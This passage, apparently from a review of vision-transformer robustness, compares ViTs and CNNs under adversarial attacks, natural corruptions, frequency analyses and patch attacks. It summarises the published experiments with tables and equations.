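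Later accounts tend to state the result more strongly. In *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of how transformers fail, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) write that under matched conditions CNNs can "match or even outperform" ViTs against attacks such as PGD. The ResNet-50's largest lead is 0.06 points, which supports "match" better than "outperform". They also write that CNNs collapse less often during adversarial training, though the ResNet-50 collapsed too when trained with the transformer's optimizer.

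### Texture patches

In a second test, augmentation did explain the gap. Bai and colleagues used the Texture Patch Attack, a black-box attack that covers small parts of an image with patches from a prepared dictionary of textures. They allowed four patches, covering at most 10% of the image in total. They tested networks without adversarial training, because these already withstood the attack fairly often. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, although the two were equally accurate on clean images.

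DeiT-S had trained with heavy augmentation and the ResNet-50 had not, so Bai and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 with every combination of RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. RandAugment alone raised its accuracy under attack to 24.3%, MixUp alone to 31.5% and CutMix alone to 49.1%. CutMix and RandAugment together gave the best result, 52.4%. When the attack used ten patches instead of four, the ResNet-50 trained with both scored 34.5%, 5.6 points more than DeiT-S.

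CutMix probably helps because it resembles the attack, training the network on images in which a rectangle from another image hides part of the object. More augmentation is not always better, since adding MixUp to CutMix reduced the score from 49.1% to 39.8%.

The 52.4% figure comes from the best of eight ResNets, while only one DeiT-S was tested. A closer match is the ResNet-50 that used all three methods, as DeiT-S did. That ResNet-50 scored 48.6%, and DeiT-S scored 47.7%. This comparison is better evidence that the two are about equally robust than a comparison with the best ResNet, at least for patches of this kind. Patches optimized against the attention weights are a different test.

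### Conflicting verdicts on natural images

Bai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for images not altered to fool a network. They found that transformers are much more robust on these images and attributed the difference to architecture. They tested the networks on ImageNet-A (difficult photographs), ImageNet-C (blur, noise and similar corruptions) and Stylized-ImageNet (objects with their texture replaced but their shape kept). The ImageNet-C score is a network's error relative to that of AlexNet, an early CNN, so lower is better.

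| Network and training | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error score | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, its own recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, the recipe of DeiT-S | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained to imitate DeiT-S | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a ResNet-50 | 10.9% | 49.3 | 11.9% |

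No training recipe brought the ResNet-50 up to DeiT-S, and neither did distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's class probabilities. The best recipe kept SGD and added RandAugment and MixUp. Bai and colleagues also ran a longer comparison, with 300 epochs of training, between DeiT-S and a ResNet-101 that had twice as many parameters and almost the same clean accuracy. DeiT-S led by only 1.6 percentage points on ImageNet-A (19.2% against 17.6%), but it remained ahead on all three datasets.

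Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) also set out to align training in their RobustART benchmark, but found the reverse. Transformers resisted adversarial attacks better than CNNs and natural corruptions worse. They trained 49 published designs for 100 epochs each, with the same learning-rate schedule and light augmentation (random crops, flips and changes of colour). CNNs used SGD, while transformers and MLP-Mixers used AdamW because their training fails with SGD.

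| | Bai and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | ResNet-50 and DeiT-S | 49 designs |
| Heavy augmentation | for DeiT-S, and in some runs for ResNet-50 | none |
| Training before the attacks | adversarial, at 4/255 | standard |
| l-infinity radii | 4/255 | 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 |
| Score under attack | share of all test images | share of the images classified correctly before the attack |
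| Result under attack | equal | transformers ahead |
| Result on natural images | transformer ahead | CNNs ahead |

### Why the results on attacks differ

The two results on attacks are compatible because they concern different networks at different radii. Without adversarial training, Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S was also ahead at a radius of 0.001. The smallest radius in RobustART is about twice that, which is only half a brightness step.

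Tang and colleagues ran nine attacks and computed a worst-case score, the percentage of images on which a network withstands all nine. At the smallest radius, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% and Mixer-B/16, which has no attention, scored 19.9%. Wide ResNet-101-2, a ResNet variant with more filters per layer, scored 9.6%. ViT-B/16's score fell to 0.06% at the middle radius and to zero at the largest. The ranking also depends on the radius for single attacks. Under PGD, DeiT models beat ResNeXts (another ResNet variant) at 0.5/255 but lost to them at 2/255.

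The scoring method somewhat favours the transformers. ViT-B/16 classified only 66.7% of clean images correctly, so its 22.3% score amounts to 14.8% of all test images. The Wide ResNet's share of all test images is at most 9.6%, so ViT-B/16 still leads.

The RobustART transformers had this lead at half a brightness step without heavy augmentation, which weakens the explanation that such augmentation made transformers harder to fool in the early results. Tang and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 with DeiT's full recipe, and its worst-case score fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. Measured as a share of all images, the score barely changed, from 14.8% to 14.0%. The optimizer is harder to rule out as an explanation because it differed between the two families in the main comparison. When Tang and colleagues trained four CNNs with AdamW, ResNet-50 and RegNetX became less robust in most tests, but the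 accuracy of MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, rose from 11.4% to 21.6% under PGD.

Robustness also varied within each family. Swin models, which use local windows and a grid that shrinks in stages, behaved more like CNNs, doing worse than ViTs under attack but better on natural images. Among CNNs, Wide ResNet-101-2 scored more than twice as high as RepVGG-B3 (9.6% against 4.1%), although the two have almost the same size and clean accuracy. The gap between one transformer and one CNN could therefore vary considerably depending on which networks are compared.

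RobustART includes some adversarial training, but the models it compares are not matched. Training against 20-step PGD at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8% for ResNet-50, but only from 66.6% to 60.1% for ViT-B/16. Tang and colleagues infer that adversarial training suits transformers better. But ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters, and its clean accuracy without adversarial training was almost ten points lower, so it had less to lose.

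When each training batch contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, ViT-B/16's clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0%, while that of CNNs fell. The attacked images may have acted as data augmentation, which the transformer had lacked. When Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeiT's training recipe, clean accuracy did not rise (75.1% before, 74.7% after), but they also used a much smaller perturbation radius in training.

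### Why the results on natural images differ

The two studies do disagree on ImageNet-C, mainly because of augmentation. Their ResNet-50s had similar error scores, 57.9 in Bai and colleagues' study and 58.6 in RobustART. But DeiT-S, trained with heavy augmentation, scored 48.0, while RobustART's ViT-B/16, trained with light augmentation, scored 70.0. Training the ViT-B/16 with DeiT's recipe lowered its error score to 58.5, level with the ResNet-50. It also raised clean accuracy by more than eight points, so light augmentation had left the transformer weak on ordinary images as well as corrupted ones.

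Heavy augmentation also helps CNNs, but less than it helps transformers. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the best combination improved the ResNet-50 by 4.6 points on ImageNet-C, compared with the 11.5 points that ViT-B/16 gained from DeiT's recipe. Which architecture does better under equal augmentation therefore depends on how strong the augmentation is, so neither light nor heavy augmentation is a neutral choice. ViT-B/16 with DeiT's recipe and DeiT-S still differ by about ten points. The two studies used different transformers and somewhat different settings, and their results don't show which of these differences explains the gap.

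The choice of models and test sets also affects the comparison. Tang and colleagues' claim that CNNs do better on natural images holds on ImageNet-C, where ResNeXt-101, Wide ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 took the first three places. On ImageNet-A, however, Swin-B, a transformer, came first and ResNeXt-101 second.

### Should each network keep its own recipe?

Pinto, Torr and Dokania object to the attempt to equalize training recipes. In a workshop paper, *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), they reported that CNNs can be about as robust as transformers to shifts in the data when the two have similar pre-training and fine-tuning. They recommended studying how the training stages interact with the architecture instead of looking for intrinsic properties of transformers.

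*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022), a longer study by Pinto and colleagues, criticizes Bai and colleagues for comparing a weakened transformer with an old CNN, which is of limited help to someone who wants the most robust model available. Bai and colleagues had cut DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removed parts of its regularization. Pinto and colleagues also reject the parameter count as a measure of capacity. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have about 305 million parameters, but the first needs 15 billion arithmetic operations per image and the second needs 61 billion.

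The objection is strong when choosing a model, but weaker when asking what attention contributes. Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch runs also partly address it, since DeiT-S stayed ahead on natural images in those runs.

Pinto and colleagues compared published networks from four families, ViT, Swin, BiT and ConvNeXt, without changing their training recipes. All were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The main experiments test performance on images under distribution shift, detection of images from unknown classes, and the reliability of the networks' confidence scores. They include no adversarial attacks, so they bear on Bai and colleagues' claim about natural images but not on the result at 4/255.

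Three networks with 86 to 88 million parameters allow a fairly close comparison on natural images. ConvNeXt-B, a CNN, reached 52.6% on ImageNet-A, compared with 49.7% for Swin-B and 24.2% for ViT-B/16, which are both transformers. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, the three reached 48.6%, 45.1% and 18.2% respectively. Swin-B therefore scored much closer to the CNN than to the other transformer on both datasets, which is hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' view that self-attention is the key to robustness on such images. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) also opposes that view, reporting that CNNs with selected elements of transformer design can outperform transformers on shifted images.

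Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention, which can take in the whole image at once, keeps a network from relying on the easiest clue. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to tell two classes apart. After fine-tuning the networks on these images, they replaced one half at random. Every network still scored at least 95.7% with random photographs but fell to roughly 50%, the level of chance, with random digits. ViT-L/16 deviated slightly, with 95.7% and 52.8%. Both transformers and CNNs had learned the digit and ignored the photograph.

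Neither architecture was consistently better on other tests. ConvNeXt models relied less on image backgrounds than the transformers did. When an image combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, ViT-L/16 followed the shape most often, in 47.2% of cases. But the Swin models followed the shape less often (27.0% and 30.1%) than the ConvNeXts (30.6% to 37.0%).

How the test images are preprocessed can matter as much as the choice of network. In the main experiments, BiT-R101x3 had 78.2% clean accuracy and 27.1% on ImageNet-A. With a different preprocessing pipeline, the same trained network scored 84.2% and 53.1%. Preprocessing may therefore also help explain the weak BiT result behind Paul and Chen's large ratio on ImageNet-A.

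## Explanations from image frequencies

Without adversarial training, ViTs withstand very small perturbations better than most CNNs. The most common explanation concerns spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across an image. According to this explanation, CNNs depend on fine detail, which attacks mostly alter, while attention in ViTs smooths it out.

### Fine and coarse patterns

A cloudless sky has a low spatial frequency because it varies slowly across a photograph, while the weave of a fabric has a high one. In an image 224 pixels wide, the highest-frequency pattern possible alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel, so it repeats 112 times.

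The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For an image $x$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns,

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}$$

where $F(u,v)$ describes the wave that repeats $u$ times down the image and $v$ times across it. Each $F(u,v)$ is a complex number. Its amplitude is the strength of the wave, and its phase fixes where the light and dark bands lie. An inverse transform restores the image exactly.

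The example below uses a row of four pixels. Each perturbation changes every pixel by one brightness step, so all three have the same l-infinity size. The last column shows the result of replacing each value with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour (the last pixel's neighbour is the first).

| Perturbation | Amplitude at 0, 1 and 2 repeats | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| constant: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
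| slow: 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 2.8, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| alternating: 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Averaging leaves the constant perturbation unchanged, weakens the slow one and erases the alternating one. An operation that does this is called a low-pass filter, while a high-pass filter keeps fast patterns and removes slow ones.

### The argument and its evidence

The explanation has four steps:

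1. CNNs rely more on high frequencies than ViTs do.
2. Attacks put much of their energy into high frequencies.
3. Attention averages over tokens, so it acts as a low-pass filter.
4. Attention therefore weakens adversarial perturbations, which makes transformers harder to attack.

The evidence that CNNs rely more on high frequencies than ViTs do is fairly consistent. Benz and colleagues measured accuracy on filtered clean images. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on web images was more accurate than ViT-L/16 when the filter removed only the highest frequencies, but less accurate when it removed more. When the filter removed low frequencies, the ViTs lost accuracy fastest. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also reports that CNNs depend more on high-frequency texture. However, not all transformers behave like a plain ViT. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*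 (2022) found that Swin-B and two other modified transformers were more accurate than ViT-B on high-frequency content and about as accurate on low-frequency content.

Whether attacks favour high frequencies depends on the images. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) reject the view that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise, and report that their frequencies differ clearly between CIFAR-10 and datasets derived from ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the network also matters. In its tests, networks trained on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while those trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were much more sensitive to low frequencies than to high ones.

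Shao and colleagues tested the link to robustness most directly. They attacked each network with 40-step PGD and split the perturbation into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which is similar to the Fourier transform. They then added only the low or only the high frequencies to the clean image. The table gives accuracy at a radius of 0.003, or about three-quarters of a brightness step.

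| Network | Clean accuracy | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 68.1% | 60.7% | 24.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 64.3% | 53.1% | 14.6% |
| T2T-ViT-24 (hybrid) | 82.2% | 79.2% | 31.1% | 12.3% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 64.7% | 32.5% | 10.7% |
| ViT-B/16-Res (hybrid) | 84.0% | 81.4% | 29.2% | 8.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 79.0% | 24.4% | 8.1% |
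| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 66.3% | 17.1% | 3.2% |

The networks that best withstand the high-frequency part of the perturbation also best withstand the whole perturbation, with one small exception. Some of this agreement comes from the design of the test. The high-pass filter keeps 73% of the frequency components (192 × 192 of 224 × 224), while the low-pass filter keeps 2% (32 × 32), so the high-frequency version is much closer to the original attack. Shao and colleagues filtered each perturbation only after PGD had finished, so neither version is the strongest possible attack within its band. The high frequencies did more damage than the low ones to every network in the table, including the plain ViTs.

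Shao and colleagues also present pictures of what the networks' first blocks compute. Edges and lines are obvious in the CNNs' pictures but hard to find in those of ViT-B/16. To make the pictures the same size, however, they enlarged the ViT's input from 224 to 1,792 pixels on a side, so each 16 × 16 patch covers only 2 × 2 pixels of the original image and has little room for an edge. The pictures are therefore weak evidence of how the ViT processes images at the normal size.

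### Attention as a low-pass filter

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, describe attention as a smoothing operation with learned weights. They applied the Fourier transform to the feature maps (the grids of numbers passed between layers) of ResNets and ViTs, and compared the amplitudes at the highest and lowest frequencies. ResNets tended to amplify high frequencies, while ViTs tended to reduce them. Within the ViT, attention reduced high frequencies except in the early layers, where it increased them. The fully connected networks between attention layers also increased them.

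They then added random noise to images, one narrow frequency band at a time. The ResNet lost more accuracy from high-frequency noise and the ViT from low-frequency noise. This fits the argument, but random noise is much weaker than an attack, whose pattern is tailored to the network and the image. Two networks can respond differently to random noise in some band and still be equally easy to fool with an attack.

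*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the low-pass claim. Because attention weights are positive and sum to 1, applying an attention matrix repeatedly makes all tokens increasingly alike, until only their common part remains. This holds for any softmax attention, whatever the queries and keys.

The proof concerns the limit of many layers of pure attention. For one attention head, Wang and colleagues give the bound

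$$\|H[\text{SA}(X)]\|\le\sqrt{\frac{n\,e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|\;\|H[X]\|$$

where $H[X]$ is the part of the signal that varies from token to token, $\text{SA}(X)$ is the output of the head, $n$ is the number of tokens, $\alpha$ is the largest absolute attention score before the softmax, and $\|W_V\|$ is the most that the value matrix can stretch a vector. With 197 tokens, the square root lies between 1 and about 14. The bound therefore guarantees a reduction in one step only if the value matrix shrinks vectors enough to offset that factor.

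Real ViTs also have shortcut connections. Wang and colleagues show that these raise the factor in the bound above 1, so the variation between tokens need not vanish. They still expect this variation to shrink relative to the part that tokens share as networks get deeper. They study the accuracy of deep ViTs and treat the smoothing as a defect. Amplifying the weakened high-frequency part raised accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points.

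### Smoothing tokens does not smooth pixels

The argument that attention makes ViTs robust is incomplete, because attention smooths differences between tokens, while the frequencies of an attack describe differences between pixels. Before attention, a linear map called the patch embedding turns each patch into one token. With 16-pixel patches, the tokens form a 14 × 14 grid, and a pattern across this grid can repeat at most 7 times. The embedding encodes finer detail in the numbers that make up each token. In ViT-Base, a patch and a token each contain 768 numbers, so the embedding can preserve all of the detail.

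A checkerboard that alternates at every pixel shows what follows. Because 16 is an even number, every patch receives the same small pattern $d$, and the embedding $E$ adds the same vector $Ed$ to every patch token. Attention then averages the tokens $x_j$ with weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to 1 (for simplicity, over patch tokens only):

$$\sum_j a_{ij}(x_j+Ed)=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j+Ed$$

Averaging preserves the perturbation at full strength. Suppose the attacker instead makes whole patches alternately lighter and darker. In pixels this is a coarse pattern that repeats 7 times across the image, but it alternates from token to token, so an average with equal weights cancels it completely. In this example, averaging over tokens preserves the finest pattern in the image and removes a coarse one, which is the reverse of what the argument requires.

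The calculation leaves out normalization and the perturbation's effect on the attention weights. The embedding might also respond only weakly to a checkerboard. $Ed$ would then be close to zero, and the ViT would be insensitive to the checkerboard because of its learned embedding, not because of attention. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, reports that the learned filters of such embeddings have an oriented structure, so they respond to some patterns inside a patch.

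Benz and colleagues computed universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools a network on many different images. At a radius of 10/255, the universal perturbation for ViT-B/16 succeeded on 93.9% of images, compared with 91.9% for ResNet-50. The perturbations for ViTs show visible tiles, which Benz and colleagues attribute to the division into patches. Averaging preserves patterns that repeat from patch to patch, which may explain why these perturbations work, but the pictures alone do not establish this.

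### Attacks on amplitude and phase

If common attacks happen to favour high frequencies, they may put CNNs at a disadvantage. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) examined this possibility in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. They transformed each image into amplitudes $M$ and phases $\phi$ and let the attacker change either of these or the pixels:

$$X'=\text{clip}\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left\{\max(M\odot\delta_{\text{mag}},0)\;e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\right\}+\delta_{\text{pixel}}\right)$$

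Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, and the clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. An amplitude attack adjusts only the factors $\delta_{\text{mag}}$, a phase attack only the shifts $\delta_{\text{phase}}$, and a pixel attack only $\delta_{\text{pixel}}$. In each case, up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent lower the quantity

$$\lambda\,L_2(X',X)-\text{CE}(f(X'),y)$$

which rewards a small change to the image $X$ and a high cross-entropy loss for the correct class $y$. A large $\lambda$ gives a weak attack.

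Kim and colleagues compared the three attacks at equal image quality because the attacks have no common radius. They measured quality mainly by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the image changes more. A ratio of 40 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 brightness steps, and 50 decibels to about 0.8. They attacked two ResNets, two ViTs, DeiT-S and Swin-B.

| Attack | Larger changes | Small changes (above 45 to 50 decibels) |
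|---|---|---|
| pixels | transformers as robust as ResNets, or more | transformers more robust |
| amplitude or phase | ResNets more robust | ViTs and DeiT-S about equal to ResNets |

The ranking of the two families therefore depends on what the attacker changes. Of the three attacks, the pixel attack was the strongest against the ResNets, and the phase attack was the strongest against the ViTs and Swin-B. DeiT-S was more vulnerable to the pixel attack, like a ResNet, and Kim and colleagues suspect this is because it had learned partly by imitating a CNN. A DeiT-S trained without this imitation was more vulnerable to the phase attack. The transformers had more pre-training data than the ResNets in the main experiments, but a comparison of networks trained only on ImageNet gave similar results.

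The phase attack mostly distorted high frequencies on ResNet-50 and low frequencies on the other networks. Kim and colleagues then restricted the attack to a single frequency band. Attacking only the highest frequencies was the least effective version against ViT-B, but against ResNet-50 it was more effective than the unrestricted attack.

An ideal search could not produce that last result, because an unrestricted attacker can always choose to change only the high frequencies. The optimizer must have failed to find better attacks. The same reasoning applies to the phase attack on ViTs. A pixel attack can also produce any image that a phase attack produces, by adding the difference between that image and the original. If the phase attack succeeds more often at the same image quality, the pixel attack has failed to find some adversarial examples.

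Some of the ViTs' apparent strength against pixel attacks may therefore come from a search that works less well on them. Kim and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They moved in a straight line from a clean image to its attacked version and recorded how the features of ViT-B and Swin-B changed. The features changed direction sharply on the way to a pixel attack, which makes it harder for small gradient steps to make progress, but moved in a steadier direction on the way to a phase attack. A poor search is unlikely to be the whole reason for the ViTs' lead, since plain ViTs also led at a radius of 0.001 under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search.

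Another experiment combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these mixtures to the class of the phase image, while ResNet-50 did so for only 2.0%. Both almost never chose the class of the amplitude image (0.3% and 0.1%). This is good evidence that ViT-B depends more on phase than ResNet-50 does. Kim and colleagues also report that ViT-B reached 85.6% accuracy after they cut all amplitudes by 90%, but this is less informative because scaling every amplitude by the same factor only darkens the image and leaves its content intact.

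### Filtering adversarial examples

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, asked which frequencies of a finished adversarial example cause networks to misclassify it. They attacked networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, mostly with 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. They then passed the clean and attacked images through a low-pass filter, which they widened gradually from letting through only the coarsest patterns to letting through the full image.

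When a filter kept only the low frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, CNNs (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet) were almost equally accurate on clean and attacked images. As the filter let through higher frequencies, accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of about 40% and then fell to 0%, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. The attack on these networks therefore works through middle and high frequencies.

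With transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B), accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, and the gap then widened quickly. Accuracy on attacked images also ended at 0%. The same contrast appeared on the other two datasets and with three other attacks (the fast gradient sign method, C&W and AutoAttack).

Image size may explain some of the difference. A CIFAR image is 32 × 32 pixels, which ViT-B/16 would cut into only four patches, so researchers commonly enlarge such images to 224 × 224 for ViTs. If the transformers received enlarged images and the CNNs did not, their frequency scales are not comparable. All the original image's detail would lie in the lowest seventh of the enlarged image's frequency range, so an attack on that detail would count as low-frequency.

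The results for adversarially trained CNNs do not have this problem, because the networks being compared share the same design. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet-28-10 against 10-step PGD. As the filter widened, accuracy on attacked images now levelled off at the network's robust accuracy instead of rising and then collapsing. A gap in accuracy between clean and attacked images was already present at low and middle frequencies.

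Chen and colleagues confirmed the shift by combining the lower frequencies of an attacked image with the higher frequencies of its clean version, and the reverse. The middle and high frequencies of the attack caused most of the errors in the ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of them in the adversarially trained ResNet-18. Attacks on the adversarially trained network also had less energy at high frequencies and more at low and middle ones. This agrees with earlier work, described in the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), in which adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations.

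### Where a network is weak and how weak it is

Frequency describes where a network is weak better than it predicts how large a change the network can withstand. After adversarial training, a CNN is weakest at low and middle frequencies, and Chen and colleagues found the same for transformers with standard training. Yet the accuracy of those transformers fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while the adversarially trained CNN of Mądry and colleagues kept 44% under AutoAttack on the same dataset. Chen and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained transformer, so it is unknown whether adversarial training would shift its weakness too.

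The low-pass property of attention cannot explain differences between ViTs, because it holds for every softmax attention matrix. In Shao and colleagues' tests, ViT-B/16 scored 20 points higher under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.001 when trained with sharpness-aware minimization than after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. The property also does not obviously explain Bai and colleagues' result at 4/255, where a ResNet-50, which has no attention, matched DeiT-S after a change of activation function.

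In Benz and colleagues' filtering tests, MLP-Mixer responded to the loss of frequencies more like a CNN than a ViT. Mixer-B/16 was as robust as ViT-B/16 under PGD at 0.3 of a brightness step, but the C&W attack needed an average l2 change of 0.375 to change its prediction, almost the same as for ResNet-50 and well below the figure for ViT-B/16. Mixer's reliance on high frequencies would lead us to expect the C&W result but not the PGD result.

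Shao and colleagues' comparison of ViT-B/16 with ViT-B/16-Res, which puts a ResNet in front of the transformer, is the closest thing to a controlled test because the two models match in size and pre-training data. At a radius of 0.003, adding the ResNet raised accuracy from 64.3% to 81.4% against the low frequencies of the attack and lowered it from 53.1% to 29.2% against the high frequencies. Accuracy against the whole perturbation fell only from 14.6% to 8.4%, so the ResNet shifted the weakness towards high frequencies much more than it changed total robustness. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, accuracy fell further, by about 12 points, so greater reliance on high frequencies may still reduce a network's robustness at very small radii.

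## Attacks confined to patches and aimed at attention

Most of the attacks described so far change every pixel slightly, whereas an adversarial patch changes the pixels in one small region by any amount. At the usual 16 × 16 pixels, a patch covers 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image, the same area that ViT-B/16 or DeiT turns into one token. In the first comparisons with such patches, ViTs were easier to fool than CNNs, the reverse of the ranking at very small perturbation radii. A later attack that also searched for the best patch position fooled both kinds of network almost every time.

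### How one token can dominate a layer

In self-attention, the softmax gives each token a weight proportional to the exponential of its score (the scaled dot product of query and key). If all 197 scores are equal, each token gets 1/197 of the weight, or about 0.5%. If an attacker then raises one token's score by 8, its exponential grows by a factor of $e^8\approx 2{,}981$, and its weight becomes 2,981/(2,981 + 196), or about 94%. Raising the score by 4 gives the token only 22% of the weight, and raising it by 2 gives it 3.6%.

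If the attacker's key matches the queries of most tokens, the attention step adds nearly the same attacker-controlled vector to all of those tokens in a single layer. In a ResNet-50, by contrast, a 16 × 16 patch affects at most 121 (11 × 11) of the first layer's 12,544 output positions, and its influence spreads further only in later layers. The patch can produce large values, but it cannot increase its own weight at the expense of other positions because the convolution's filter weights are fixed.

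Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, examined when one key can match almost every query. They simulated an attention layer with random inputs and let the attacker change one token so that at least 95% of queries would place 99% of their attention weight on it. The attacker needed a smaller change when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors were longer, and when the average input was further from zero. When the average input is far from zero, the queries and keys form two separate clusters, so moving one key into the query cluster brings it close to nearly all queries.

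Trained ViTs seem to meet these conditions. The first layer's combined query and key matrices could stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 0.8 in a randomly initialized network, compared with 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B.

### Networks with the same training

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) made the best-controlled comparison in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They trained a ResNet50 with exactly the settings of DeiT-small and a ResNet18 with exactly those of DeiT-tiny. The two networks in each pair had similar size and clean accuracy. The attack replaced one to four 16 × 16 pixel squares, each aligned with the token grid, and adjusted their pixels for 10,000 steps. The table gives the fooling rate, which is the share of images misclassified under attack among those that both networks had classified correctly. A lower rate means the network is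 more robust to the attack.

| Network | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 61.5% | 95.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ResNet50 | 30.6% | 59.3% | 77.1% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | 39.4% | 73.8% | 90.0% | 96.1% |

An attack on one patch fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet50. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong class, the attack succeeded 24.9% of the time on DeiT-small and 7.4% on ResNet50. Natural corruptions fooled ResNet50 more often, with a rate of 18.2% against 7.4% for DeiT-small when 96 of the 196 patches were corrupted. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which can give little weight to a corrupted patch but a lot to one the attacker has optimized.

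Their best evidence for this is MLP-Mixer, which divides images into the same squares but has no attention. Its base model had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to that of ResNet50, so dividing images into squares cannot by itself make a network vulnerable. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) also found that ResNets and MLP-Mixer consistently withstand such attacks better than transformers. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Swin was about as robust as the CNNs, and LeViT, a hybrid with convolutional layers, fell between the two families.

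Training details also affect robustness within one architecture family. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, adding group normalization alone raised the fooling rate of a ResNet18 with weight standardization from 51.3% to 71.1%. This 20-point increase is two-thirds as large as the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet50.

### Attacks on the attention weights

Gu and colleagues used an attack designed for CNNs. Patch-Fool, which Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, designed for ViTs, uses attention both to choose the patch's position and to optimize its content. It looks for the square $p$ and the perturbation $E$ that maximize the classification loss $J$:

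$$\max_{p,\,E}\ J(X+\mathbb{1}_p\odot E,\;y)$$

$X$ is the image as a list of squares, and $\mathbb{1}_p$ restricts the change to square $p$. The attack chooses $p$ by adding up the attention that each token receives from all others, over all heads of the fifth layer, and taking the token with the highest total. It optimizes $E$ by gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss plus a small multiple of the attention that token $p$ receives in every layer. When the gradients of these two terms conflict, it removes the part of the attention gradient that would lower the cross-entropy loss.

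Fu and colleagues tested published DeiT and ResNet models on 2,500 ImageNet images. CNNs have no attention weights, so for the ResNets they placed the patches where the loss gradient was largest. The table shows robust accuracy when the attack uses only the cross-entropy loss, with the transformer's result first in each cell.

| Pair | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, ResNet-18 | 4.0%, 12.7% | 0.1%, 2.6% | 0.0%, 0.1% |
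| DeiT-S, ResNet-50 | 6.3%, 24.0% | 0.2%, 6.7% | 0.0%, 1.0% |
| DeiT-B, ResNet-152 | 22.1%, 22.6% | 1.3%, 7.4% | 0.0%, 1.3% |

With one patch, the largest pair of models, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, had about the same accuracy. Adding the attention term lowered DeiT-B to 19.0%, slightly below ResNet-152. Using attention to choose the patch's position also had little effect. DeiT-S kept 7.4% accuracy with a randomly placed patch, only 1.2 points more than with the chosen position. Ordinary gradient ascent on the patch's pixels therefore causes most of the accuracy loss.

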